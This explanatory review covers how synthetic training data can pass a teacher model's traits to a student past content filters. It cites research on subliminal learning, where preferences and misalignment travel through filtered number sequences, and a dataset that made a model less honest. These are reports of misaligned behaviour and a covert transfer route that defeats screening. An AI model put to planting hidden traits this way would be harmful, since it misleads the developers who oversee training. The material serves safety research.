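# Limits of content-based screening for synthetic training data

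## Synthetic training data and what a safety screen is asked to show

Synthetic data is text written by a language model, called the teacher, and used to train a language model, called the student. Before training, developers screen the text for harmful content, accepting or rejecting examples by what the words mean. They use keyword lists, automatic classifiers, a second language model as judge, or human readers. This content-based screening rests on the assumption that a harmful dataset contains something harmful that a person or a program could find. Experiments since 2025 have cast doubt on that assumption, because students picked up preferences, and in some cases misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with their developers' intentions), from text in which neither people nor filters found anything related.

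In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The base model is the model a teacher or student starts from, before the change under study.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The developer freezes the model's weights, the numbers set by earlier training, and trains only a small addition to them. For a layer with a d-by-d weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by d), and the layer then uses W + BA. The rank r sets the size of B and A. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

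A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer puts in front of a conversation, and it does not change the model's weights. Researchers often use one to give a teacher a trait, meaning a disposition that shows in behaviour, such as a favourite animal, a habit of flattery, or misalignment.

### Why developers train on model-written text

Web text is plentiful, but developers have little control over its content. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company Pleias and several universities, adds that web crawls contain little explicit reasoning and that some site owners now try to keep their pages out of training sets. A teacher model can generate text of kinds the web lacks. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company uses synthetic data partly to fill in domains, languages, tasks and formats where specialised examples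 are rare.

Synthetic training data can produce large gains. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its largest open model, describes using another company's model to turn statements from Wikipedia articles into factual questions. NVIDIA then added the questions to 100 billion tokens of late pre-training for a smaller model. The smaller model's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40.24% to 50.16%.

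Much synthetic text starts from something a person wrote. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, for instance by turning a web page into questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes this as cheaper than having a large model generate text from nothing, with better coverage. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that models trained on rephrased text alone learned no faster than models trained on web text. Models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same prediction error five to ten times faster at larger data budgets. Because the meaning of rephrased text comes from the source document and the wording comes from the model, a check that compares the rewrite with its source tests only the meaning.

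Developers now train models on very large amounts of synthetic data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a family of open models, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. The largest model in the family trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. The 8 trillion figure counts tokens generated rather than tokens trained on, so these numbers do not give the exact synthetic share, but it was clearly not small. Pleias trained models of up to 13 billion parameters entirely on synthetic text, using a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles.

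For the leading closed models, the best evidence comes from the summaries of training content that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources these summaries must cover. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the teachers of GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data for the Gemini 3 Pro models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, states that some of the synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market.

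So the practice is standard at all three companies, and each uses its own models as teachers. None of them discloses what share of its training text is synthetic. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grades these documents, counts 80 published summaries and lists 46 models whose summaries the lab could not find. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which assesses Anthropic's summary, notes that Anthropic does not list the models that generated the synthetic data. An outsider therefore cannot tell which models were the teachers or what traits they had.

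### One dataset from teacher to student

NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra describes in detail how NVIDIA built a dataset to teach the model to handle unsafe requests. NVIDIA began with about 45,000 English examples from an earlier model in the series. The prompts came from various sources. For each prompt, NVIDIA chose a response policy, and a teacher model wrote an answer that fit the policy, along with reasoning about the safety guidelines.

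NVIDIA then wanted the same behaviour in other languages, so it used a model to translate the examples into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese, producing roughly 270,000 translated examples. To catch bad translations, it translated each one back into English, scored how close its meaning was to the original, and dropped those that scored below 0.8, about 10–15% in each language. People spot-checked the highest- and lowest-scoring examples to confirm that the filter was removing real failures. NVIDIA then drew about 15,000 of the remaining examples per language and added the English set, for a total of about 135,000.

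The student was the pre-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra. These examples were one part of its much larger fine-tuning mixture, which also included about 370,000 conversations about using a computer terminal. The model then went through reinforcement learning, in which it learned from scores on its own attempts, and a further round of distillation from more than ten specialised teachers.

The filter did a useful but narrow job. A score above 0.8 is evidence that a translation kept the meaning of the English example, but not that the English answer was good, let alone that a model will behave well after training on 135,000 such answers along with the rest of the mixture. NVIDIA would have to evaluate the trained model to learn how it behaves.

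Some training leaves no teacher-written dataset to screen. In the last round of distillation in the same report, the student writes the text and the teachers supply guidance on each token, so checking every word of the text would not reveal what the teachers contributed.

### Three ways data can do harm

The most obvious danger in synthetic training data is harmful content. NVIDIA (2026) reports a mild case in the model card for its smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The company audited its synthetic data and found that some teacher models occasionally produced reasoning and answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. A student model trained to imitate such text may repeat the slant. NVIDIA used keyword and pattern filters to remove every matching example. Content-based screening was built for this kind of problem, where the harmful material is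 in the text and can be found by someone who knows what to look for.

Data can also be harmless in content and still change the student unexpectedly. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it emerged that a dataset for teaching business skills had made the model less honest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites the case and notes that the data looked like ordinary training material unrelated to honesty. The paper defines a side effect as a change in behaviour outside the subject of the training data. Here the meaning of the examples may well be the cause, but it is hard to foresee how they will change the student. The same difficulty could arise with a dataset written entirely by people.

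The harm may instead come from a non-semantic signal, a statistical pattern that affects the student but is not part of the data's meaning. The standard example is a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, described here from the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). The researchers gave a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loved owls, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the numbers. This student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Misaligned teachers also passed on misalignment through numbers.

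Real datasets do not always fit under one of these headings. Programming examples with security holes are harmful in themselves, and they can also make a student misaligned in conversations unrelated to code. It can also be hard to show that a signal is non-semantic. Gisler and colleagues used paraphrased sentences instead of numbers and checked their data with two model judges and a keyword search, but could not fully rule out subtle differences in meaning. The distinction still matters because it determines what a better filter could achieve. A sharper classifier helps detect hidden nationalism. Screening the business-skills data would require predicting how the model generalises, which is a different skill from recognising bad text. The owl numbers may have no relevant meaning for a reader to find.

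### Lowering a risk and certifying its absence

A developer can use a screen for two purposes, which are easy to confuse. The more modest one is to make harm less likely. If a set of one million documents contains 1,000 harmful ones and a filter catches 900 of them, the filter was worth running, even though 100 remain and nobody knows which they are. NVIDIA's removal of nationalistic answers was screening of this kind.

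Large developers also describe their screening efforts in public statements. OpenAI lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material) as measures "intended to avoid or remove illegal content". Anthropic lists filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking. Google mentions filters for pornographic, violent and other harmful material. These descriptions are reasonable, but none of the three developers gives a miss rate, and the European form does not require one.

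Certifying means giving evidence strong enough to rule out a specified harm at a specified level of confidence. Few developers would explicitly claim that their filters do this, but a developer who skips testing the student model because its training data passed the filter is relying on the filter as if it did.

For its claim to hold, a certificate for a dataset would need every part of a statement like this: "With 95% confidence, base model M, after fine-tuning on dataset D by procedure T, shows behaviour B at most one percentage point more often than M did before, on questions of type Q."

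A safety screen has to test for a specific harm because no one can test whether data is "safe" in general. Ye and colleagues point out that the space of possible side effects is too large to check. They study one behaviour at a time, using a written description and a set of test questions, most of which do not mention the behaviour. Certifying that a dataset does not make a model flatter users would leave open whether it makes the model dishonest.

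The certificate must name the student model because training adjusts existing weights, and the same text can change two models differently. Ye and colleagues found that many of their datasets kept their effect in models of other families and sizes. This is a reason to worry about data that has harmed one model, but finding no harm in one model is not enough to clear a dataset for all of them.

The training procedure includes the number of passes over the data, the size of each adjustment, the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the other data in the mixture. Results on rephrased web text show that the same kind of data can have quite different effects when used alone and when mixed with other data, and there is no obvious reason why harmful effects would be different.

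The level of confidence is the part developers most easily overlook, because failing to find an effect feels like finding that there is none. Ye and colleagues count a dataset as producing a behaviour only when the student's rate rises above the 95% confidence interval around its earlier rate. This is a sensible way to detect effects because it guards against false alarms, but a developer certifying a dataset needs to guard against missed effects. Suppose a model showed a bad behaviour in 2% of its answers before training, and in 3 of 100 test answers afterwards. The difference could easily be chance, but the result is also compatible with a true rate of about 8%, four times the old one. To certify that the rate had risen by no more than one percentage point, the developer would need to test far more answers.

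All four parts concern how the student behaves after training, whereas a filter classifies examples before training. Even a known miss rate would not show how the student will behave, because it measures only how many harmful examples got through. As far as anyone could tell from reading them, the business-skills data and the owl numbers contained no harmful examples, so even a filter that never missed one would have passed both datasets.

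## How a trait can pass through data that does not mention it

Several groups have repeated the owl experiment. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) use a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loves cats, thinks about them all the time and should let this show in its answers. The teacher then answers thousands of requests unrelated to animals, such as a request to continue the sequence 378, 232, 489, 550 with more random three-digit numbers. A program removes every answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. The student trains on the remaining answers without the system prompt, and the researchers then ask it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

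*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in the original study by Cloud and colleagues removed 23–38% of the teacher's answers. Each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. The filter checked only the format, but a list of digits and commas cannot mention an owl, so the 48-point rise in owl answers did not come from a mention the filter missed.

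Fine-tuning on numbers might by itself change a model's preferences, so the experiment needs a control student, a copy trained the same way on data from a teacher without the trait. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran this comparison for cats on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The untrained model named cats in 3.1% of its answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%. Vo and colleagues used the same model but gave their teachers a preference for owls by fine-tuning rather than prompting. Their students named owls in 55.6% of answers, while the untrained model named them in none of 300.

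Traits can also pass through data other than numbers. Cloud and colleagues used computer code and written-out reasoning, and Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, found that animal preferences passed through lists of minerals, lists of names and summaries of news stories. The strength of the effect varied widely. With the news summaries, a preference for whales came to dominate the student's answers, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all.

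In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect grows with the amount of data when the trait is misalignment. They gave a teacher a malicious system prompt, had it write text for unrelated tasks, removed explicit traces of the trait and trained students on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 examples. On 300 test questions, model judges rated 10.7%, 23.0% and 33.7% of these students' answers unsafe, respectively, compared with 2.0% for the control student. Human raters gave slightly higher figures. Asked how to make money quickly, the control student suggested selling unused belongings online, while the student trained on the most data suggested online scams. A developer who test-trains a model on a small sample of a dataset could therefore miss an effect that the whole dataset would produce.

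### Why one training step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem. As Egan and colleagues state it, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the training data, provided the two models started from the same weights. (Gradient descent is the basic method of training: it changes every weight a little, in the direction that most reduces the error.)

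Zhang and Chen (2026) give a short version of the argument in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. Let Δ be the change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher, and J the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes a little. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the base model's by about JΔ. The student begins as the base model and trains to close this gap, so its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The step points at least partly towards the teacher if its dot product with Δ is positive. That product is proportional to ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, the squared length of JΔ, so it is positive unless JΔ is zero, in which case the student does not move.

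A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Both weights are 0 in the base model. The task output, which the training data records, is a + b. The trait output, which nobody trains on, is b. The teacher is the base model with b changed to 1, so its task output is 1, while the student's is 0.

The student now trains on the task output alone, with half the squared gap between its task output and the teacher's as the error. Raising a and raising b close the gap equally well, so gradient descent raises both. After one step with a step size of 0.1, each weight is 0.1, and the student's trait output has risen from 0 to 0.1 although no example contained the trait output. If training continues, the student settles at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, where it matches the teacher's task output and has half of the teacher's trait.

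Suppose instead that the task output is just a. The teacher and the student both have a = 0, so their task outputs already agree and there is no error to reduce. Training therefore leaves the student's weight b at 0.

The effect also depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point. In the example where the task output is a + b, a student that starts at a = 2 and b = 0 has an output of 2. This is too high, so the same training lowers both weights. After one step b is −0.1, further from the teacher's value than before.

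Zhang and Chen ran an experiment on small image networks that resembles the first two cases. They trained a base network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then corrupted a teacher by swapping the labels for trousers and sandals. The student started from the same base network and learned only to match the teacher's outputs for digits. In a narrow, fully connected network, the student picked up the swap at about 41% of the teacher's rate. In small convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, it picked up almost nothing. Zhang and Chen calculated how much of the relevant weight change was visible in the digit outputs. For the convolutional networks, it was close to zero, as in the toy case where the task does not use b.

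The theorem covers one small step near the shared starting point, but real training takes thousands of steps. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, tested what happens further away. Their digit-recognising network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that played no part in the teacher's training. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It then recognised 54.3% of real digits, against 10% by chance. When the researchers raised the teacher's learning rate, so that its weights moved further from the start, the student's accuracy fell to chance while the teacher's was still 94.8%. The spare outputs carried almost as much information about the digits as before, but a student at the old starting point could no longer use it. In a similar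 set-up, Li and colleagues got 75.2% accuracy with shared starting weights and 9.5% without them.

The theorem explains how a trait can begin to pass, but not how far it will go. It concerns weights, and a small move towards the teacher's weights may not produce any behaviour that a test would detect. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a developer cannot conclude that nothing will pass just because the starting weights differ. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) discusses one exception, in which hidden effects that researchers create by selecting examples from existing preference data carry over to other models.

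In the proof, the meaning of the text matters only through its effect on J, which content-based filters do not measure.

### Which tokens carry the signal

The theorem does not identify how an owl-loving teacher's numbers differ from any others. Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled. A language model uses an internal list of a few thousand numbers to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000. It cannot score them all independently, so raising one token's score also shifts the scores of unrelated tokens. Zur and colleagues found that telling a model it loves owls makes the token "087" more likely, and that telling a model it loves a certain number makes certain animals more likely. If this is how the trait passes, an owl-loving teacher writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student that learns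 to do the same also becomes more likely to say "owl".

The coupling itself seems real. Chauhan and Shah found it for nearly all of 56 animals. In a small Llama model from Meta, it appeared for 1 of 20 animals before the model was trained to follow instructions and for 18 of 20 afterward. The coupling also appeared to depend on how common the animal's name is, but they found that this came mostly from the way it was measured.

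The evidence that couplings exist is stronger than the evidence that they carry the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Schrodi and colleagues left entangled tokens out of the training data, students still picked up the teacher's preference. It also reports that a student with a preference for cats never answers "cat" when asked about its least favourite animal. If training had simply raised the word's score, "cat" should appear there too.

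Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared the accounts statistically. They took families of 30 traits, such as 30 favourite colours, trained a student for each trait, and recorded how much each trait gained in every student. They then tested which measurements could predict the resulting table. Across twelve settings, measures built on entangled tokens correlated with the table at −0.13 to 0.44. A measure based on the teacher's internal activations did much better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81.

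Schrodi and colleagues proposed instead that the trait passes through divergence tokens, the positions in the data where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. For example, after "412, 5", an owl-loving teacher would most likely continue with a 3 and a cat-loving teacher with a 7. At most positions the two teachers agree, so the student learns nothing there about which of them wrote the text.

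The evidence for this account comes from masking, or leaving chosen positions out of the training error. Schrodi and colleagues' masking eliminated the effect according to Nief and colleagues, but only largely suppressed it according to *Imprinting* (2026). *Imprinting* extends the test from numbers to ordinary answers, using one teacher disposed to avoid harm and one disposed to accept it. About 2% of positions were divergence tokens, and masking them removed a substantial part of the difference between the two teachers' students, compared with masking the same number of other positions at random.

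A filter could not find divergence tokens by matching particular words. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's answers. To find the divergence tokens, a developer has to run the teacher alongside another teacher with a different disposition, which requires some idea of the trait in question.

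### What the student learns from them

Divergence tokens locate the signal but don't explain how training on a few unusual digits gives a student a love of owls. Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on steering vectors. As a model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to make some behaviour more likely, such as talking about cats.

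Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's data. They measured the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one, and the student's vector as the average change in its activations from fine-tuning. The two became closely aligned during training, while the alignment for a control student stayed around 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

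Blank and colleagues also intervened on both vectors. When they kept the cat prompt but removed the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. When they dropped the prompt and added only the vector, the preference passed. Undoing the change along the student's vector after training removed more than half of its new behaviour. This last result is weaker than the first, and they do not claim that the vector explains everything.

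Adding a cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats and also slightly changes which digits it writes, in a way specific to that model's weights. A filter removes the talk of cats but leaves the digits. A student with the same weights can learn to reproduce those digits by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. The same vector would change the digits differently in another model, which would explain why the trait usually doesn't transfer between models.

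If the trait travels as a vector, traits that no vector can produce should not transfer. Among 16 animals, adding the vector to Qwen2.5 had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not acquire a preference for any of the four. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) also supports this account, using teachers that researchers steered directly with a vector. It found that fine-tuning a student on such a teacher's data imprints the vector in the student, at the same layers where the researchers had applied it to the teacher.

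Blank and colleagues found that students acquired the trait when trained with Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Students trained with plain gradient descent, the method the theorem describes, learned to predict the numbers about as well but did not acquire the trait. In the original study, however, small image networks acquired it after a single step of plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to a few weights with very large gradients, which obscure the faint signal unless the method scales them down. Their result need not contradict the theorem, which guarantees the direction of a small step but not its size. They also mention that another group got the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but they could not reproduce it.

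Li and colleagues instead start from the arithmetic of training. Their central quantity is a kernel, which measures how far training on one output changes another. It is the sum, over all weights, of each weight's effect on the first output times its effect on the second. In the toy case, the weights a and b have effects of 1 and 1 on the task output and 0 and 1 on the trait output, so the kernel is 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1. Multiplying the kernel by the gap of 1 and the step size of 0.1 gives the rise of 0.1 in the trait. If the task output equals a alone, the kernel is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and the trait does not change.

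In the digit networks, the spare outputs and the digit outputs have separate final weights, so training on one can change the other only through the layers they share. Li and colleagues confirmed this by freezing parts of the student. Accuracy on digits was 8.4%, about chance, when they froze the shared layers, and 73.1%, close to the result with nothing frozen, when they froze only the final weights. They also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights and each take one training step, the student's change cannot oppose what the teacher learned. Over many steps, this effect is one term among several noisy ones, and the researchers argue that it dominates because the noise averages out.

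The argument is less rigorous for language models. Li and colleagues trained students on the cat-loving teacher's responses to different kinds of prompt. The students named cats in 90.8% of answers after training on random numbers, 63.1% after random gibberish and 34.3% after answers to medical questions. They interpret this as a sign that random material uses more of the network, which makes the kernel larger. That may be right, but medical questions also give the teacher less freedom in what to write, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

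The kernel, steering-vector and divergence-token accounts are largely compatible, and all three could be true of the same student. A kernel describes how a training step on one output affects another, a steering vector describes what the student learns, and divergence tokens mark the places in the text that matter most.

### Whether the signal has any meaning

There is more disagreement about whether the pattern in the numbers is entirely meaningless. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. A clever enough reader could in principle find such associations if they carried the trait, but closer reading would not reveal the trait if the pattern comes from accidents in the teacher's weights.

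In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether learned associations or accidental connections in the model carry the trait. They damaged the model slightly by adding random noise to its weights, then used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should blur learned associations, so the transfer should weaken if those associations carry the trait. Noise should also add accidental connections that the teacher and student share, so the transfer should grow stronger if those connections carry it.

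With noise added, the shift in animal preference was 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. Hadley and Gultepe repeated the noisy runs with ten random seeds, and the noise alone barely changed which animals the models preferred before training. This is good evidence that transfer can work through accidental connections, but weaker evidence that it does so in an undamaged model, as they acknowledge. They tried only one way of adding noise, on two fairly small models and usually with eight animals.

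From this result they suggest thinking of the teacher as close to a random function from traits to numbers. If so, a tiger-loving teacher and a lion-loving teacher would not be especially likely to write similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong's results are evidence against this part of the account. The student of a teacher that loved emerald could gain more on green than on emerald. Across 30 conditions covering several models and kinds of data, gains were consistently larger for traits in the same group as the teacher's, such as similar colours or cities in the same region. In 75.3% of cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. Teachers with related traits also tended to shift their outputs in related ways.

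Dong and colleagues saw something similar in small datasets, where data from a teacher that preferred tigers could produce a student that preferred lions, and data from one that preferred dolphins could produce a student that preferred whales. With 1,000 examples, the student's preference for the intended animal rose more than its preference for any alternative for 2 of 16 animals. With 40,000 examples, this was true for 14. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that teachers that preferred larger and faster animals tended to generate higher numbers, but equalizing the average size of the numbers left the transfer unchanged.

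These findings can be reconciled. The prompts for emerald and green probably shift a model's activations in similar directions, and similar shifts could produce similar patterns in the numbers, even if those patterns mean nothing to a reader. The signal would then show which traits are similar, but not what they are. If so, the noise experiment's conclusion about the patterns holds, but the comparison with a random function goes too far.

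### Prompted and steered teachers

Findings conflict most sharply over teachers that get their trait from a system prompt. Blank and colleagues find that students of these teachers learn a steering vector. Hadley and Gultepe find this only in students of teachers that get their trait from a steering vector. In those students, the change in activations closely matched the teacher's vector and peaked at the layer where the researchers had added it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, although their behaviour changed at least as much.

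Hadley and Gultepe then froze the student's weights and trained only a single vector on the numbers. This passed on the trait better than ordinary LoRA fine-tuning when the data came from steered teachers, but did not reliably pass it on when the data came from prompted teachers.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups define the vector. Blank and colleagues computed it from the trait prompt itself, while the model was handling requests for numbers. Hadley and Gultepe computed theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", relative to the average for 55 animals. A student could learn the first vector without shifting toward the second. But the difference in definitions does not explain why training a vector from scratch failed. That vector could point in any direction, although the researchers restricted it to one layer.

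The two groups also used different models. Blank and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, while Hadley and Gultepe used an older Gemma and Llama 3.1. Results for Llama 3.1 are inconsistent. Hadley and Gultepe found that students trained on data from prompted teachers named the target animal almost every time, but Nief and colleagues, who regard subliminal learning as an artefact of LoRA, saw no transfer in that model.

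How the teacher got its trait may also affect whether anyone can detect the signal before training. Hadley and Gultepe found traces of the trait in the original model's gradients when the data came from steered teachers, but not when it came from prompted ones.

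## When the transmission happens and when it fails

A student does not always pick up its teacher's trait. According to Nief and colleagues' summary of the original study, Cloud and colleagues reliably got the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they got it for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. OpenAI does not publish how its service trains a model, so researchers have mostly studied when the effect occurs in open models, where they can change one setting at a time.

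### LoRA rank and the amount of data

Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, using datasets of 10,000 number sequences each. As they raised the LoRA rank, subliminal learning grew stronger and then weaker. Qwen named cats in 9.5% of its answers before training, while its students named them in 10.7% at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256. The rank that produced the strongest effect differed between animals, and the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, in which case a developer could avoid it by not using LoRA.

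That conclusion has not held up. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at every rank. Low ranks need larger steps, so the lowest-rank students had barely changed during training. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the inverted U disappeared, and the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, the rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers and the fully fine-tuned student in 3%.

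Full fine-tuning also transmitted the trait when there was enough data. A cat preference transferred strongly with 500,000 sequences. With a million, the fully fine-tuned student of a teacher that preferred owls named owls in 86% of its answers. The sequences had to be distinct. Students trained 40 times on the same 10,000 sequences learned to reproduce them, but at high ranks they still showed a weaker cat preference than students trained twice on 25,800 sequences.

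Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can fit the numbers either by memorising them or by adopting the preference that shaped them. Memorising takes more capacity with every new example, while adopting the preference does not. A student with many trainable weights and few examples can therefore memorise the numbers without adopting the preference. They tested this by adding a penalty that pulls the trained weights towards zero. At rank 128, with 10,000 examples, the student named cats in 0% of its answers without a penalty and in about 80% with one. Developers use low ranks and penalties partly to stop fine-tuning from disturbing a model's other behaviour, but here both made the student more likely to adopt the preference.

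The 87% is close to a worst case, because Feng and colleagues reported results for each rank at the learning rate that transmitted the most of the trait. A developer would more likely choose the learning rate at which the model best predicts unseen sequences. At that learning rate, the preferences for cats and dolphins were still transmitted at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs were hardly transmitted at any rank.

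Two findings by Blank and colleagues also turned out to depend on the training set-up. In their steering-vector tests, preferences for rabbits and frogs did not transfer. Feng and colleagues trained the same model with rank 1 and a higher learning rate, and both preferences transferred strongly, though a preference for leopards still did not. Blank and colleagues could not produce the effect with plain gradient descent, but Feng and colleagues did so with 100,000 distinct sequences. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it in a small model, Pythia-160M, using plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning together.

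### The prompt at training and at test

Qwen's default system prompt gives the model's name and its maker. Nief and colleagues trained and tested students with this prompt, with a similar one naming ChatGPT, and with an empty one. Before training, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. A rank-32 student trained and tested with the Qwen prompt named them in 50.4%, but the same student tested with an empty prompt named them in 12.9%. The rise from 8.9% to 12.9% may have little to do with the trait, because the figure stayed between 10.7% and 13.1% at every rank under the empty prompt, while it ranged from 1.0% to 50.4% under the Qwen prompt.

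Matching prompts did not guarantee the effect. With the ChatGPT prompt at both stages, a rank-8 student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers. For owls, switching from the Qwen prompt to the ChatGPT prompt removed the effect, and the best result fell from 21.4% to no more than 1.5%.

The researchers then switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. Most of the effect remained when it was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere else. The word had appeared in every training example, so the student could attach the preference to it. In students trained with an empty prompt, the fixed markers between conversation turns had the same role.

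Egan and colleagues found a similar dependence. Their eight new tasks for passing on animal preferences covered minerals, names, news summaries, lists of colours, chemical elements and musical instruments, and two kinds of written-out reasoning. All eight tasks passed on the preference for at least some animals, and lists of names worked for all nine animals tested. In the two reasoning tasks, the students showed little of the trait until the researchers added a suffix to the test questions to match the reasoning format. The experiments all used Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA, as groundwork for a method of finding unknown traits. They show that many kinds of data can carry a preference, but provide little evidence about other models or ways of training.

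### Datasets that seem to have no effect

Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* reports the same result for the standard procedure in both that model and Llama 3.2 3B, even with a retuned learning rate. However, a method for reconstructing the teacher's prompt from its data produced prompts naming the right animal, so the trait was recoverable from datasets that had barely changed the students.

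The researchers suspected that the students couldn't learn the trait in the form the data carried it. The teacher's trait came from a system prompt, so they made the training more like learning a new prompt. In one version, they added 16 random tokens or emojis to the student's system prompt during training and testing. In another, they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. With either change, the Llama models picked up the trait. This fits the finding about the word "Qwen", because extra tokens that appear in every example give the student more places to attach a preference.

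Some reported failures of transmission may also be measurement errors. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet brought up the teacher's animal when answering everyday questions. Nief and colleagues counted only answers that contained the target word, so they did not count "wolverine", which they mention some students of wolf-loving teachers often chose.

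A dataset that leaves one student unchanged may still change another with the same base model if the developer trains it at a different rank, on more examples or with a different prompt. A negative result therefore applies to the combination of data and training, not to the data alone.

### From one model to another

The original study found that traits passed from teacher to student through numbers when both came from the same base model, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues tested their explanation by adding each model's own trait vector to its activations and measuring how well the model then predicted numbers from a teacher with the trait. The vector helped most reliably with numbers the same model had generated. Adding OLMo's vector made OLMo, an open model from another developer, worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Training does not push a student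 toward a vector that doesn't help it fit the data.

Experiments with teachers and students from different model families have mostly found weak transfer or none. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen students named cats in 57–80% of their answers. The Llama students did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. Nemotron counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the control student. Direct training on letter counting brought Nemotron to 80.9%, which shows that it could learn the task.

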